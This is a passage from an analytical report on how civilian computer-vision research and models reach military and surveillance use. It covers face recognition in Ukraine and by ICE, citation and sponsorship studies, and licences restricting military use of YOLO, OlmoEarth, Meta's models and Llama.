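Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's vice prime minister, told Reuters that officials used the software to find dead soldiers' social media accounts and inform their families, according to The Japan Times (2022). He said Ukraine did not use it on its own dead, according to TRT World's *Ukraine claims using facial recognition to identify slain Russian soldiers* (2022). *Seeing Through the Fog of War*, a summary of reporting by The New York Times, says officials also used it to identify prisoners of war and check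 the identities of civilians travelling inside Ukraine. A wrong match could lead officials to tell the wrong parents that their child had died, or to detain a traveller by mistake.

By April 2022, Ukraine reported scanning the faces of more than 8,600 dead Russian soldiers and contacting 582 families, according to IAPP's *Ukraine's use of facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers could backfire* (2022). This contact rate of about 7% doesn't measure how often the software succeeded, because officials may have identified a soldier without finding a relative, or decided not to write. Some families received a photograph of the body, and military analysts warned that this could harden support for the war.

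Most descriptions of the software's accuracy come from satisfied users. Leonid Tymchenko, a deputy interior minister, tested it in the first weeks of the war on pictures of Russian soldiers from Telegram. According to *Ukraine’s ‘Secret Weapon’ Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company* (Bergengruen, 2023), he was astonished when nearly every search seemed to produce an exact hit. The software could often identify dead men whose eyes were closed or whose faces were partly burned. However, research for the US Department of Energy found that decomposition reduces accuracy.

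A plausible hit also needs checking. At a false-match rate of one in a million, a search of 10 billion images would return 10,000 false matches, so Clearview must use a far stricter threshold, show only the closest faces, or do both. Its results link to web pages, which give a careful user more to compare. The journalist James Clayton describes a case in which a suggested profile included a shirtless photo, and a tattoo on the man's left shoulder matched the one on the body. That is much stronger evidence than the face alone. But the check took time and was possible only because the shoulder was undamaged. A soldier at a checkpoint may not have time for such a check, and the person stopped may not have a tattoo to compare.

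Researchers at Bellingcat, an investigative group, also used face recognition to identify Russian soldiers filmed mailing looted goods home. They used FindClone, a Russian service built on photos from the social network VKontakte. Like FindClone, Clearview drew on photos from Russian social media.

### Mobile Fortify

In the United States, immigration officers use face recognition to decide whom to detain. In 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave its officers a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which is unrelated to Corsight's main product, Fortify. ICE told them in an internal email to use the app on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025). Until then, the government had used such checks mainly at ports of entry, where travellers expect to prove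 who they are.

An officer using ICE's face recognition app points a phone at someone's face. The app searches government photographs and displays the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation, according to user manuals described in 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. It can also identify people from their fingerprints.

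The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, first officially confirmed the supplier of ICE's Mobile Fortify app in its 2025 inventory of AI uses, which named the Japanese technology company NEC, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. This official disclosure is better evidence than the anonymous officers' accounts in the Gaza case. Biometric Update's *ICE’s facial recognition app is new* points out that NEC's face recognition suite, NeoFace, is more than a decade old and that British police have used it for the same kind of officer-initiated search since 2023. NEC therefore sold its matching software for identifying people, and ICE's app extended that use to immigration stops on the street.

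Published figures for the gallery's size vary. In 2025, the user manuals listed 200 million images. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that, according to federal records, the DHS databases behind the app held more than 1.2 billion by February 2026. It also reported that agents had scanned American protesters. The two image counts may cover different sets of images, because the app does not necessarily search every stored image each time. If it did, a sixfold increase in the gallery would mean six times as many false matches at the same threshold.

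Neither number measures how often an officer sees the wrong person's record. That depends on NEC's match threshold, the lighting and whether the person is on file. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), from a group of privacy and civil rights organisations, accuses ICE of treating a match as a definitive determination of immigration status. The most recent DHS policy known to the coalition forbids using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement.

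The coalition is right to separate a match from a person's status. As with Abu Toha, the system can identify someone correctly even when the information on file about them is wrong. Someone may have become a citizen since an official last updated their record, and the phone would show the old entry beside a correct photograph. An officer who treats the screen as final has no reason to check the papers that person is carrying.

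ICE has been extending face recognition to local police. In June 2026, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported a plan to give them an app that uses a person's face to check their immigration status. The plan covers more than 1,200 departments in 32 states and a database of 250 million images, according to Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026). Two weeks later, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) found that some forces already had the app.

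Senate Democrats have introduced a bill to bar ICE and the border agency from using face recognition, Biometric Update reported, but ICE has kept building its systems. *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026) reports that by October the agency was linking its enforcement databases through a common layer of data and AI software, with 12 AI applications already in use. Linked databases could help an officer catch an outdated record, but they could also copy the error into more databases.

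### Where the faces come from

Developers of face recognition software train a network on one set of photographs so that it learns to distinguish faces. The software then compares a new face with a second set, called the gallery, to find a match. Deleting someone's picture from a gallery stops the software from finding them there, but deleting it from the training set does not change a network already trained on it.

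ICE's gallery comes from government records, and Israel built part of its gallery by photographing Palestinians at checkpoints. Clearview took its images from the web without asking the people in them. Its collection has grown from 10 billion images in 2022 to about 60 billion faces, according to the headline of a Czech article by Vlačihová. The article, *60 miliard tváří*, finds European enforcement of privacy law against the company disappointing so far. In Britain, Clearview is still fighting a fine from the privacy regulator. It argues that its technology doesn't monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The second argument is believable, because Clearview would have little to sell without its gallery.

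Training photographs are harder to trace, but one transfer is well documented. In September 2014 Matt Zeiler, the head of the startup Clarifai, emailed a founder of the dating site OkCupid to ask for its users' photos, according to PPC Land's *OkCupid gave nearly 3 million user photos to a facial recognition startup*. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Clarifai received photos of nearly 3 million people, along with demographic and location data. Clarifai later worked on Project Maven.

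Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) summarises allegations that OkCupid's founders had a financial stake in Clarifai, and that Clarifai paid nothing for the site's data, including photos people had uploaded to find a date, and signed no agreement on its use. OkCupid's privacy policy had promised to share information only with certain kinds of company, such as service providers and business partners, and Clarifai was not one of them.

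Clarifai used OkCupid photos to build software that estimates a face's age, sex and race, according to Riverfront Times' *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be Powering Facial Recognition Tech*. Such software does not by itself identify individuals. Clarifai's known work on Maven was object recognition in drone video, and no public evidence shows that anything it learned from the dating photos reached the military.

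Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing* reports that the FTC had already gone to court over the matter in May 2022. The agency announced a settlement in 2026. OkCupid and its owner, Match Group Americas, neither admitted nor denied the allegations, which included "extensive efforts to conceal and deny" the transfer. MediaPost's *OKCupid Gave User Photos To Facial Recognition Company, FTC Charges* reports that the companies agreed not to misrepresent their privacy practices and to file compliance reports for ten years.

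The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) names Match Group Americas and the subsidiary that runs OkCupid as defendants, but not Clarifai. The FTC brought the case over a broken promise to users, more than eleven years after the photos left the site. By then, any model trained on them could have gone through many versions and reached many customers.

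## How much civilian vision research ends up in military or surveillance use?

The cases so far show that civilian perception models can end up in attack drones, targeting systems and checkpoint cameras. They don't show how often this happens, because a list of known cases leaves out secret uses and models that militaries never used. Two research teams have tried to measure the field as a whole, one by following citations from research papers to patents and the other by investigating the companies that sponsor the main conferences. Both found extensive ties to surveillance or the military, but neither measured what share of civilian models militaries use for targeting.

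### From papers to patents

*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) covers papers from CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, from 1990 to 2020, and the patents that cite them. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2025, and according to the journal's press release, the corpus contains more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents. The study took the links between papers and patents from an existing database. A manual check found that over 99% of the database's links were correct (its precision) and that it contained 78% of the true links (its recall).

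Six researchers read 100 papers from 2010 to 2020 and 100 patents that cite them, and recorded the most specific kind of human data each document dealt with.

| Data the technology extracts | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Human body parts, mostly faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole human bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences | 1% | 5% |
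| Unspecified "objects" or "images" | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human things | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to 90% of papers and 86% of patents, matching the shares in the *Nature* version. The 100 papers were drawn only from those that at least one patent cites, so the 90% may not hold for the rest of the field.

For the full corpus, the team searched the patents for nearly 60 words and phrases that suggest surveillance. A paper counted as used in surveillance if any patent citing it contained one of these terms. By this measure, the number of papers used in surveillance rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

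The 2023 preprint gives the counts behind that increase. Patents cited 664 papers from the 1990s, and 50% of those papers were cited by at least one surveillance patent. For the 2010s, the figures were 2,327 papers and 79%. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents therefore rose 5.5-fold, from about 332 to about 1,838. If the share had stayed at 50%, the number would still have risen 3.5-fold because patents cited more vision papers. Most of the increase reflects the growth of the field and its commercial use, and a smaller part reflects the rising share.

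Some of the rise in the share may also come from the way the team counted. Suppose each patent has a 50% chance of containing one of the words. A paper cited by one patent then has a 50% chance of counting as used in surveillance, while a paper cited by three has a chance of about 88%. The share of papers would rise if more patents cited each paper, even if patents were no more likely to contain the words. The preprint counts more than 11,000 surveillance patents, which is only about half the patents in the corpus.

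Comparing paper titles gives better evidence that the subject of the research changed, because it doesn't depend on the word list. Titles from the 1990s were more likely to include "shape", "edge" and "surfaces", while titles from the 2010s were more likely to include "semantic", "action" and "person".

### What counts as surveillance

The word list includes "surveillance", "prisoner" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "street", "office" and "ad", so it would count a patent for a games console that responds to hand gestures or a car that detects obstacles in the street. To test each word, the researchers read ten random patents containing it. They dropped words that proved unreliable, such as "store", which usually referred to computer memory. With a sample this small, even if all ten patents are relevant, up to about a quarter of the patents containing that word could still be irrelevant,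 at the 95% confidence level.

Kalluri and colleagues deliberately define surveillance broadly, as "gathering, extracting, or attending to data connectable to other persons". They argue that the possibility of being watched can make people afraid and lead them to censor themselves. They also point out that general methods often end up in patents for explicitly monitoring people. The drones in Ukraine support this last point, since YOLO's inventors built a general object detector and other engineers put it into weapons.

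But a definition this broad makes some other findings less informative. Kalluri and colleagues reject the idea that a few rogue institutions are responsible. Among institutions with at least ten papers cited in patents, 74% had most of those papers cited in surveillance patents, as did 83% of countries. Trinity College Dublin, where one of the study's leaders works, lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the top three sources of such research. However, if the word list matches a large share of vision patents, nearly every institution will look implicated, whatever it works on.

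Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, used a much narrower definition and got a very different answer. They used software to identify the tasks described in about 260,000 English-language vision papers from 2015 to 2019. They counted six tasks as surveillance: recognising faces, following a person from one camera to another, recognising actions, recognising emotions, counting crowds and detecting attempts to fool face recognition. About 14,000 papers, or 5.5%, covered at least one of these tasks, and the share stayed fairly stable over the period.

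The two results are compatible because the 5.5% is a share of all vision papers, while the 79% is a share of patent-cited papers from one conference. The narrower definition leaves out too much that is relevant to targeting. Acharya and colleagues excluded general object detection and vehicle tracking, so they would not count a paper on the kind of detector that steers an FPV drone. Such general-purpose tasks appeared in roughly half of 2019 vision papers.

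Neither team separated military uses from the rest. The word list treats "army", "combat" and "enemy" the same as "purchase" and "friend", so a patent for a weapon sight and one for a shopping app each add one to the total.

Kalluri and colleagues also criticise the field's vocabulary. The Week's *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents study finds* (2025) quotes Abeba Birhane, one of the study's leaders, as saying that "object" has become "an umbrella term which is often synonymous with 'people'". One paper in the sample was presented as improving object classification and never mentioned humans in its text, but tiny print in a figure showed classes such as "person sitting". The criticism fairly describes how these papers read to outsiders, but it is weaker evidence of concealment, because engineers use "object" for anything a detector can put a box around, including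 cats and traffic lights.

### Why a patent is not a deployment

Many patent owners never make what their patents describe, and they may cite a paper as background without using its method. In *Lens or Prism?*, Roach and Cohen (2012) compared firms' patents with survey answers from the firms' research laboratories. They found that firms' strategies for patenting and citing make citations a less accurate measure of how much firms use public research. References to papers and other non-patent documents still tracked that use better than references to earlier patents did. Kalluri and colleagues relied on this better kind of citation.

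According to the published version of *Lens or Prism?*, patents also appear to miss knowledge that moves privately or through contracts. Much of the military use in the preceding sections came about this way. Clarifai supplied Project Maven under a contract, and a Ukrainian company that fine-tunes YOLO has no need to patent the result. The patent record includes many products that no army or police force uses, and it probably leaves out some of the drones that are flying now. The first error raises the total and the second lowers it, and nobody knows which is larger.

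### Who sponsors the conferences

Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, studied sponsorship instead of citations. They looked for the sponsors of the three main vision conferences, CVPR, ICCV and ECCV, from 2004 to 2024, and found records for 36 of the 42 conferences held in those years. The records listed 503 different sponsors. After the researchers removed universities, publishers, tourism bodies and others that don't build or study the technology, 469 companies and research institutes remained.

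The researchers checked each sponsor in up to three steps. They looked for military or surveillance products on its website, then searched the web for its name with words such as "defence", and finally compared the list of sponsors with six databases of arms makers, surveillance firms and similar companies. They counted a sponsor with ties to both military and surveillance work as military.

By this method, 136 sponsors (29%) had military ties and another 70 (15%) had surveillance ties, for a total of 206 (44%). Some, such as Lockheed Martin and Anduril, are openly defence companies. Garcia and Katirai count about 30% of the 206 as not disclosing their ties, because the evidence came only from outside sources. They describe these companies as hiding their involvement. Some may be, but a large company can also leave a small defence contract off its website because few of its customers would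 care.

A sponsor's tie doesn't have to involve computer vision, because one of the six databases covers arms makers in general and another covers companies involved in Israel's military occupation. The method also gives a company that sponsored one conference the same weight as one that sponsored every year. Sponsorship packages at ECCV in 2004 cost between €3,000 and €10,000, a small sum for an electronics company that wants to recruit graduates.

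The study has no comparison group either, so the 44% figure can't show that computer vision is unusual. Many large technology companies sell to governments, and a high share of the sponsors of a database or wireless networking conference might also have military ties.

The sponsorship figures don't suggest that the field has steadily become more military. From 2009 to 2011, more than 78% of CVPR's few sponsors had military ties. The number of such sponsors later grew, but the number with no known ties grew faster. Almost no sponsors were surveillance companies until about 2014, when face recognition was improving quickly, but they have become more common since. These trends are approximate because each sponsor has a single label for the whole period. A company that sponsored a conference in 2012 and won its first defence contract in 2023 would count as military in both years.

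The breakdown by industry is more useful for tracing how models reach armies. Among sponsors that collect or label data, 79% had military or surveillance ties, mainly through contracts with defence and law enforcement agencies. That could be as few as 11 of 14 companies, but it is consistent with the demand for labelled images in Maven and Ukraine.

### Fair faces and landmines

Garcia and Katirai add two case studies. The first is a workshop on fair face recognition at ECCV in 2020, whose organisers ran a contest to build software that made fewer errors related to gender and skin colour. The contest attracted 151 participants. AnyVision, an Israeli face recognition company later renamed Oosto, labelled the images and paid for the prizes of €1,000 and €500. Its customers include Israeli authorities, and its systems operate in the occupied Palestinian territories.

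Face recognition has tended to make more mistakes on people who aren't white, so AnyVision, whose software scans Palestinians, had a reason to want a fairer model. Garcia and Katirai conclude that even research on fairness can serve surveillance. They show that AnyVision had this motive and access to the contest results, but they don't trace any entry into its products. With fairer software, checkpoints would stop fewer people because of false matches, but it would be harder for anyone to pass without the authorities knowing who they are.

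The second case, landmine detection, supports the opposite conclusion. Landmines killed or injured 6,279 people in 2024, and 90% of the victims were civilians. Researchers have used drones to film trained honeybees, which gather where traces of explosive leak from the ground, and software to find the bees in the video. Others have generated artificial microwave images of buried mines to train detectors. NATO's science programme funded this work. An army could use the same methods to clear a path for an attack, but farmers need their fields cleared either way. Garcia and Katirai acknowledge that anyone who judged the projects by their sponsor alone would miss this civilian need.

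### Two different shares

We can measure how much civilian vision research reaches the military as the share of civilian models that militaries use or as the share of military models that began as civilian ones, and the two may differ widely. Suppose developers publish 100,000 civilian vision models, and militaries adapt 200 of them and build another 50 from scratch. Then militaries have used 0.2% of the civilian models, but 80% of their own models have civilian origins.

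The real figures are unknown, but probably only a small share of civilian vision models end up in military use, while a large share of military vision models start from civilian ones. Most published models are hardly used at all, and adapting a good one takes so little work that few military developers would start from nothing. The share of military models with civilian origins is easier to measure, because it requires records only from militaries and their suppliers. ECS, for example, could presumably work out how many of its Maven models started as commercial products.

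Even an exact figure for the share of papers put to military or surveillance use would be a poor measure of the harm the research does. The original YOLO paper counts as one among thousands, although models descended from it guide drones for dozens of Ukrainian units. A field in which 1% of papers reached weapons could do more harm than one in which 10% did, if the 1% included the most useful detectors.

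### Defence money and open datasets

It is also hard to say which research is civilian. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023 in which the US Department of Defense invited grant applications. Many of the calls for "basic" research, which is supposedly done with no particular application in mind, suggested military uses. In a call for work on laser sensing, the army noted that it could support "field artillery targeting". In another call, the air force asked for ways to train target-recognition software on synthetic images so that it would work on real targets.

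These documents show what the department hoped to get, but Widder and colleagues did not trace what the researchers delivered. The documents still make the patent study harder to interpret. Carnegie Mellon, which ranks second among the study's sources of surveillance research, gets 42% of its research funding from the Department of Defense. When a military later uses work that it paid for, it is getting what it asked for rather than adopting civilian technology.

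Defence and intelligence bodies also pay for datasets that civilians use. The best known is xView, a collection of satellite images that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon's innovation unit released in 2018. It contains about 1 million labelled objects in 60 classes and covers more than 1,400 square kilometres (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, *xView*, 2018). IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, released about 1 million satellite images of how people use land in more than 200 countries. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, published aerial images with about 32,700 labelled cars.

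Lam and colleagues suggest using the xView dataset to map populations, estimate incomes and respond to disasters. In a 2019 notice, DSIAC, a US defence information centre, described the aim as new solutions for "national security and disaster response". xView's 60 object classes include fishing vessels, cement mixers and about eight kinds of truck, but no battle tanks, missile launchers or other explicitly military objects. The dataset offers military developers views from above, which everyday photographs lack. Each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a small car is about 15 pixels long and a person is too small to recognise.

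Ultralytics, a civilian company, has since made the dataset easier to use by supplying a ready-made configuration for training its YOLO models on it. The company's *xView Dataset* lists "military and defense reconnaissance" among the common applications, alongside urban planning and environmental monitoring. Images that a US intelligence agency helped release can therefore return to military use through a civilian company's free software, in the United States or anywhere else.

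One of the 60 object classes in the xView dataset is "damaged building". A relief agency could use a detector for this class to find survivors after an earthquake, and an air force could use it to check whether a strike had hit. Neither could have relied on such a detector in 2018, since the best of the three that Lam and colleagues trained had an average precision of only 0.08 for the class.

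## What do model licences forbid, and can they be enforced?

A licence is permission from the copyright holder to copy, change or distribute a work, and it can come with conditions. Some developers use those conditions to try to keep their models out of weapons. YOLO, the object detector that now helps steer drones in Ukraine, originally had almost no conditions on its use.

### Redmon leaves the field

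Joseph Redmon led the original work on YOLO as a graduate student and gave it away with his *Darknet* (2013), free software for running neural networks. A copy of YOLO's second version on the website Hugging Face still includes Hocevar's *DO WHAT THE FUCK YOU WANT TO PUBLIC LICENSE* (2004). This licence lets users do as they like with the software and requires only that anyone who edits the licence text rename the licence.

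Redmon's 2018 paper on YOLO's third version ended with worries about what militaries would do with computer vision, and a footnote acknowledged funding from the US Office of Naval Research. In February 2020 he announced on Twitter that he had stopped his vision research. He cited "military applications and privacy concerns", according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns*.

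The announcement came during an argument about a new rule at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that papers must discuss their likely effects on society. Roger Grosse, a researcher at the University of Toronto, had asked for an example of a paper that should be withheld because of such effects. Grosse thought that these effects were hard to predict and that specialists should predict them instead of a paper's authors. Redmon replied that this was "a really bad argument".

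Kevin Zakka, then a student at Stanford, thought Redmon, who was well respected, could have used his position to raise awareness of misuse instead of giving up his research. Others suggested that Redmon stick to something like medical imaging.

Others kept developing YOLO after Redmon left. Alexey Bochkovskiy and two colleagues published a fourth version in April 2020, and Ultralytics released a fifth in June. Redmon had no legal way to object, because his licence let anyone continue the work. Darknet/YOLO, the current continuation of his original software, has had a company sponsor since 2023. If Redmon meant to slow military use of the detector by leaving, he did not succeed.

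But people can have good reasons to stop contributing to something even if others will carry on. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, examine AI researchers' own part in weapons development and note that weapons using AI have recently been involved in mass killings. Redmon believed that nobody would develop face recognition if enough researchers thought about its risks. That might be true of a technology only a few people can build, but by 2020 a great many people could train a detector.

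Redmon has since done roughly what his critics suggested. In April 2026 he gave a talk, *The Real AI Alignment Problem* (Redmon, 2026), at a conference workshop on AI and peace. He is also working on vision models again, at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. This time the models have a licence that restricts military use.

### What Ultralytics allows

Ultralytics says its YOLO models have been downloaded more than 250 million times. It offers them under two licences. The free one, the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL-3.0), lets anyone use, change and pass on the software, provided that they share their source code with the people who receive it or who use a modified version over a network. Companies that want to keep their code private can buy an enterprise licence instead.

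Ultralytics says that under its free licence, the AGPL, anyone who uses its code must either publish their whole project or pay, even if they train their own model from scratch and use it only internally. But the AGPL's text lets people run a modified program privately without sharing the code.

Neither licence forbids use in weapons. A company that sells a drone containing the free version must give the buyer the source code, but the AGPL's terms are the same for military and civilian products.

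Ultralytics sets out its rules on military work in a separate document, the *Responsible Use Policy*. It bans surveillance and face recognition "used for repression or unlawful targeting". A strike that complies with the law of war wouldn't break the ban on "unlawful" targeting, even if a detector had found the target. Military and defence work isn't banned, but it needs the company's review and approval before a contract, as does police use that involves identifying or tracking people.

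The review is a real check on paying customers. Ultralytics records what each customer wants the models for, screens for sanctioned people and places when it sees risk factors, and can refuse the sale. It has much less control after the sale. Its published contract, the *Enterprise Software License Agreement & Terms*, gives customers the right to use the software "for any purpose" and contains no reference to the Responsible Use Policy. Under a final clause, the contract replaces all earlier understandings on the subject.

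Customers also own the models they train. If Ultralytics declines to renew the annual licence, products that the customer has already sold stay licensed, which would include drones that a drone maker has already sold. The standard contract has no stricter terms for military buyers, though Ultralytics may negotiate them.

Anonymous users don't go through the review. Approval comes "prior to contract", and someone who downloads the free version doesn't negotiate a contract or have to explain what they are building. Ultralytics accepts that anyone may adapt, fine-tune or deploy the free models, but maintains that the policy still binds these users and that the company can terminate their licence for a violation.

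That claim looks weak beside the company's other terms. The policy is supposed to apply to free users through Ultralytics' *Terms of Service & User Agreement*, but the model licence overrides those terms where the two conflict. Another clause disclaims any intent to restrict rights under open-source licences. The AGPL lets people run a program without accepting any agreement, and it ends their rights only if they break the AGPL itself. A weapons maker that shared its source code as the AGPL requires could probably ignore the policy.

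### Can users remove an added restriction?

The AGPL also limits developers' ability to attach extra rules to it. Section 10 forbids "further restrictions" on the rights it grants. If a program comes with a notice that places it under the AGPL but adds such a restriction, section 7 lets the user remove the restriction. On a plain reading, a user who received a detector under "AGPL-3.0, no military use" could remove the ban on military use.

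A long-running American lawsuit has cast doubt on this reading. Neo4j, a database company, released software under the AGPL plus a term called the Commons Clause, which stops others from selling it. Another company, PureThink, removed the clause and helped distribute a version under the plain AGPL. Neo4j sued, and the trial court sided with Neo4j. In a passage quoted in the Open Source Initiative's *User beware*, the court noted that the AGPL uses "you" to mean the person receiving the licence. It concluded that sections 7 and 10 stop recipients from adding restrictions but allow the original copyright holder to add them.

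In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld an early order in the case, but it marked the decision as non-precedential, so other courts don't have to follow it. PureThink's side later brought a second appeal. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software licences, filed a brief supporting the appeal, arguing that users have an "absolute right" to remove such terms, whoever added them (*SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7*, 2025). The Free Software Foundation (2025), which wrote the AGPL, filed its own brief in March 2025, objecting to what Neo4j had said about the foundation and its licence. The court has apparently not yet ruled on this appeal.

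The users have the better argument from the text. Section 7 applies to the program "as you received it", whoever added the restriction, and it would be strange to give every user a right to remove only other people's additions. Neo4j's best reply is that a copyright holder can offer its own work on any terms it likes, including terms that borrow most of the AGPL. A court could accept this and still think Neo4j should have deleted section 7 from its version.

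A win for Neo4j would probably not help Ultralytics much, because Neo4j wrote its restriction into the licence. Ultralytics publishes the standard AGPL and keeps its policy in a separate document, over which the licence takes precedence, so its free users have no added term to remove. To impose a binding ban on military use, Ultralytics would have to change the licence, and people could keep using the versions they already have under the old licence.

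### Why open-source licences don't exclude armies

Such a change would also mean giving up the "open source" label. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the Open Source Definition, the standard that most developers use. One of its ten criteria is that a licence must not stop anyone from using the program in a particular field of endeavour. The definition gives business and genetic research as examples, but the rule also covers use by armies and arms makers.

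The main reason is that a modern program can contain hundreds of packages by different authors. If one author bans military use, another bans use by oil companies and a third bans use in animal testing, anyone who combines their packages has to obey all three bans and pass them on. Authors also disagree about which uses are harmful. A general ban on military use would cover both the Russian engineers who build attack drones and the Ukrainian engineers who build interceptors to shoot them down.

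Developers who want restrictions can answer that convenience for programmers is a poor reason to let their work help kill people. The definition is a convention with no legal force, so they can write any licence they like as long as they call it something else.

In the 2022 Neo4j ruling, the court found it false for the defendants to describe their software as "open source" because it thought they had no right to remove the Commons Clause. The Open Source Initiative's *Court affirms it's false advertising to claim software is Open Source* presents the ruling more broadly, as confirmation that describing software under a restricted licence as "open source" is false advertising. The court didn't mention the Open Source Initiative or its definition.

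Some developers combine an open-source licence with one that prohibits military use. ccBT, a small file-sharing project, does this with the GPL-2.0, an older relative of the AGPL. Its documentation lists the freedom to use the software "for any purpose", then lists forbidden purposes a few lines later. A user would have a decent argument that the GPL doesn't permit the ban.

### Licences that do restrict military use

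ccBT's extra licence is a Responsible AI Licence, or RAIL. RAILs let people copy and change a model but forbid certain uses, and they require anyone who passes the model on to pass on the same restrictions. Each developer chooses which uses to forbid, so a RAIL may or may not forbid military use. The RAILs for the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion restrict discrimination and some law enforcement uses, but have no general ban on military use.

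Ai2 has written similar licences. Its earlier *ImpACT License Low Risk* requires anyone who distributes a model or a modified version to include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" of the next user's licence. The restrictions follow the model if everyone who passes it on does this, but a single omission can stop them from being passed on, and the next user may not know they existed.

Redmon's current project is OlmoEarth, a family of models for analysing satellite images. He co-wrote *OlmoEarth* (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the models. The paper describes an open licence that restricts "military, defense-related, and extractive industry applications". Guerrero, who works for the software company Voxel51, describes the licence more strongly, saying it bars military use.

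OlmoEarth wouldn't be much use for finding trucks, because its images have a resolution of 10 metres per pixel and a truck would fill about one pixel at most. It is better suited to finding ships, since a destroyer about 155 metres long spans around 15 pixels, and Ai2 lists vessel detection among the tasks that OlmoEarth does well. Vessel detection also makes it difficult to decide which uses are "defence-related". In some countries the navy polices illegal fishing, a problem that another Ai2 project works on, and a navy could use the same model to find both trawlers and warships.

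The licence may also have a gap. Herzog and colleagues describe the restricted licence as covering the datasets as well as the weights and code, but Guerrero lists the main training dataset under CC BY 4.0, which allows any use as long as the user credits the source. If that is right, a military could lawfully train its own model on the data, although it would have to write its own code or find some elsewhere. Guerrero reports that training the base-sized model in the latest version took about 1,012 hours of processor time, which would cost around $3,000 at a rental price of $3 per processor per hour.

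Ai2 gives the restriction little publicity. Its release post, *OlmoEarth* (2025), calls the models open and leaves out the limits on their use. In The AI Economy's *Ai2 Launches OlmoEarth, an Open AI Platform for Earth Monitoring*, Redmon said that everything was open source, which isn't true under OSI's definition. Conservation groups could keep running their models even if Ai2 disappeared, as Redmon pointed out, and so could an army that ignored the licence.

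Meta, like Redmon, has moved from permissive terms to restricted ones. Its Segment Anything models outline an object that the user points to, which makes them useful for labelling training images quickly. Meta released the first model in 2023 and the second in 2024, both under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no limits on use. In 2025 it released the third Segment Anything model and DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, under licences it wrote itself.

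These newer licences forbid activities covered by the US arms export rules, known as ITAR. They also forbid end uses that trade controls prohibit, "including those related to military or warfare purposes". That wording could forbid all military use, or only the military uses that trade controls already prohibit. Under the narrower reading, the second ban adds little to existing law, and an army that isn't subject to those controls could argue that it is free to use the models. The ITAR ban is clearer and probably applies to many American weapons makers, unless Meta gives them separate permission.

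The older Segment Anything models remain available under Apache 2.0, which Meta can't revoke for people who follow the licence's terms. A developer who objects to the new licence can keep using the second model and miss only the improvements made since 2024.

| Models | Terms | Military use |
|---|---|---|
| Redmon's YOLO versions | Almost no conditions | Allowed |
| Ultralytics YOLO, free | AGPL-3.0 | Allowed by the licence, though the company claims its policy also applies |
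| Ultralytics YOLO, paid | Enterprise licence | The company reviews the customer before signing |
| OlmoEarth | Ai2's own licence | Restricted |
| Segment Anything 1 and 2 | Apache 2.0 | Allowed |
| Segment Anything 3 and DINOv3 | Meta's own licences | Forbidden where arms export rules or trade controls apply, and perhaps more widely |

### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known breach of a military ban involves a language model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama. They had fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to help gather and process intelligence.

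Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised. Meta isn't publicly known to have taken legal action, and it couldn't withdraw the weights from researchers who already had them.

The breach came to light because the researchers named the model in a paper they published that June, as academics normally do. Weapons engineers have no such habit, so the fact that this breach was easy to discover is little guide to how many others there are.

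A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let US defence and national security agencies use Llama, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It later extended the permission to some American allies. Meta was entitled to do this, since a copyright holder can waive its own conditions. But the exception turned a general ban on military use into a rule about which militaries could use the model, and Meta could expect only the ones it had approved to respect that rule.

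### Finding a breach inside a weapon

A developer can't enforce a ban without knowing that someone has broken it. Ultralytics asks people to report violations by email, which is a reasonable way to learn about a shop that spies on its customers but is less likely to work for a single-use attack drone. The soldiers who launch the drone may not know what software it runs, and the engineers who do know have no reason to report it.

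The opposing side in a war is usually best placed to identify the model in a weapon. If the software in a captured drone is unencrypted, as it was in the one from Zaporizhzhia, investigators could compare its weights with those of public models. Fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly, so a close match would be good evidence of where the model came from. An intelligence service that found a match might prefer to keep it secret, because it could use the knowledge to design decoys.

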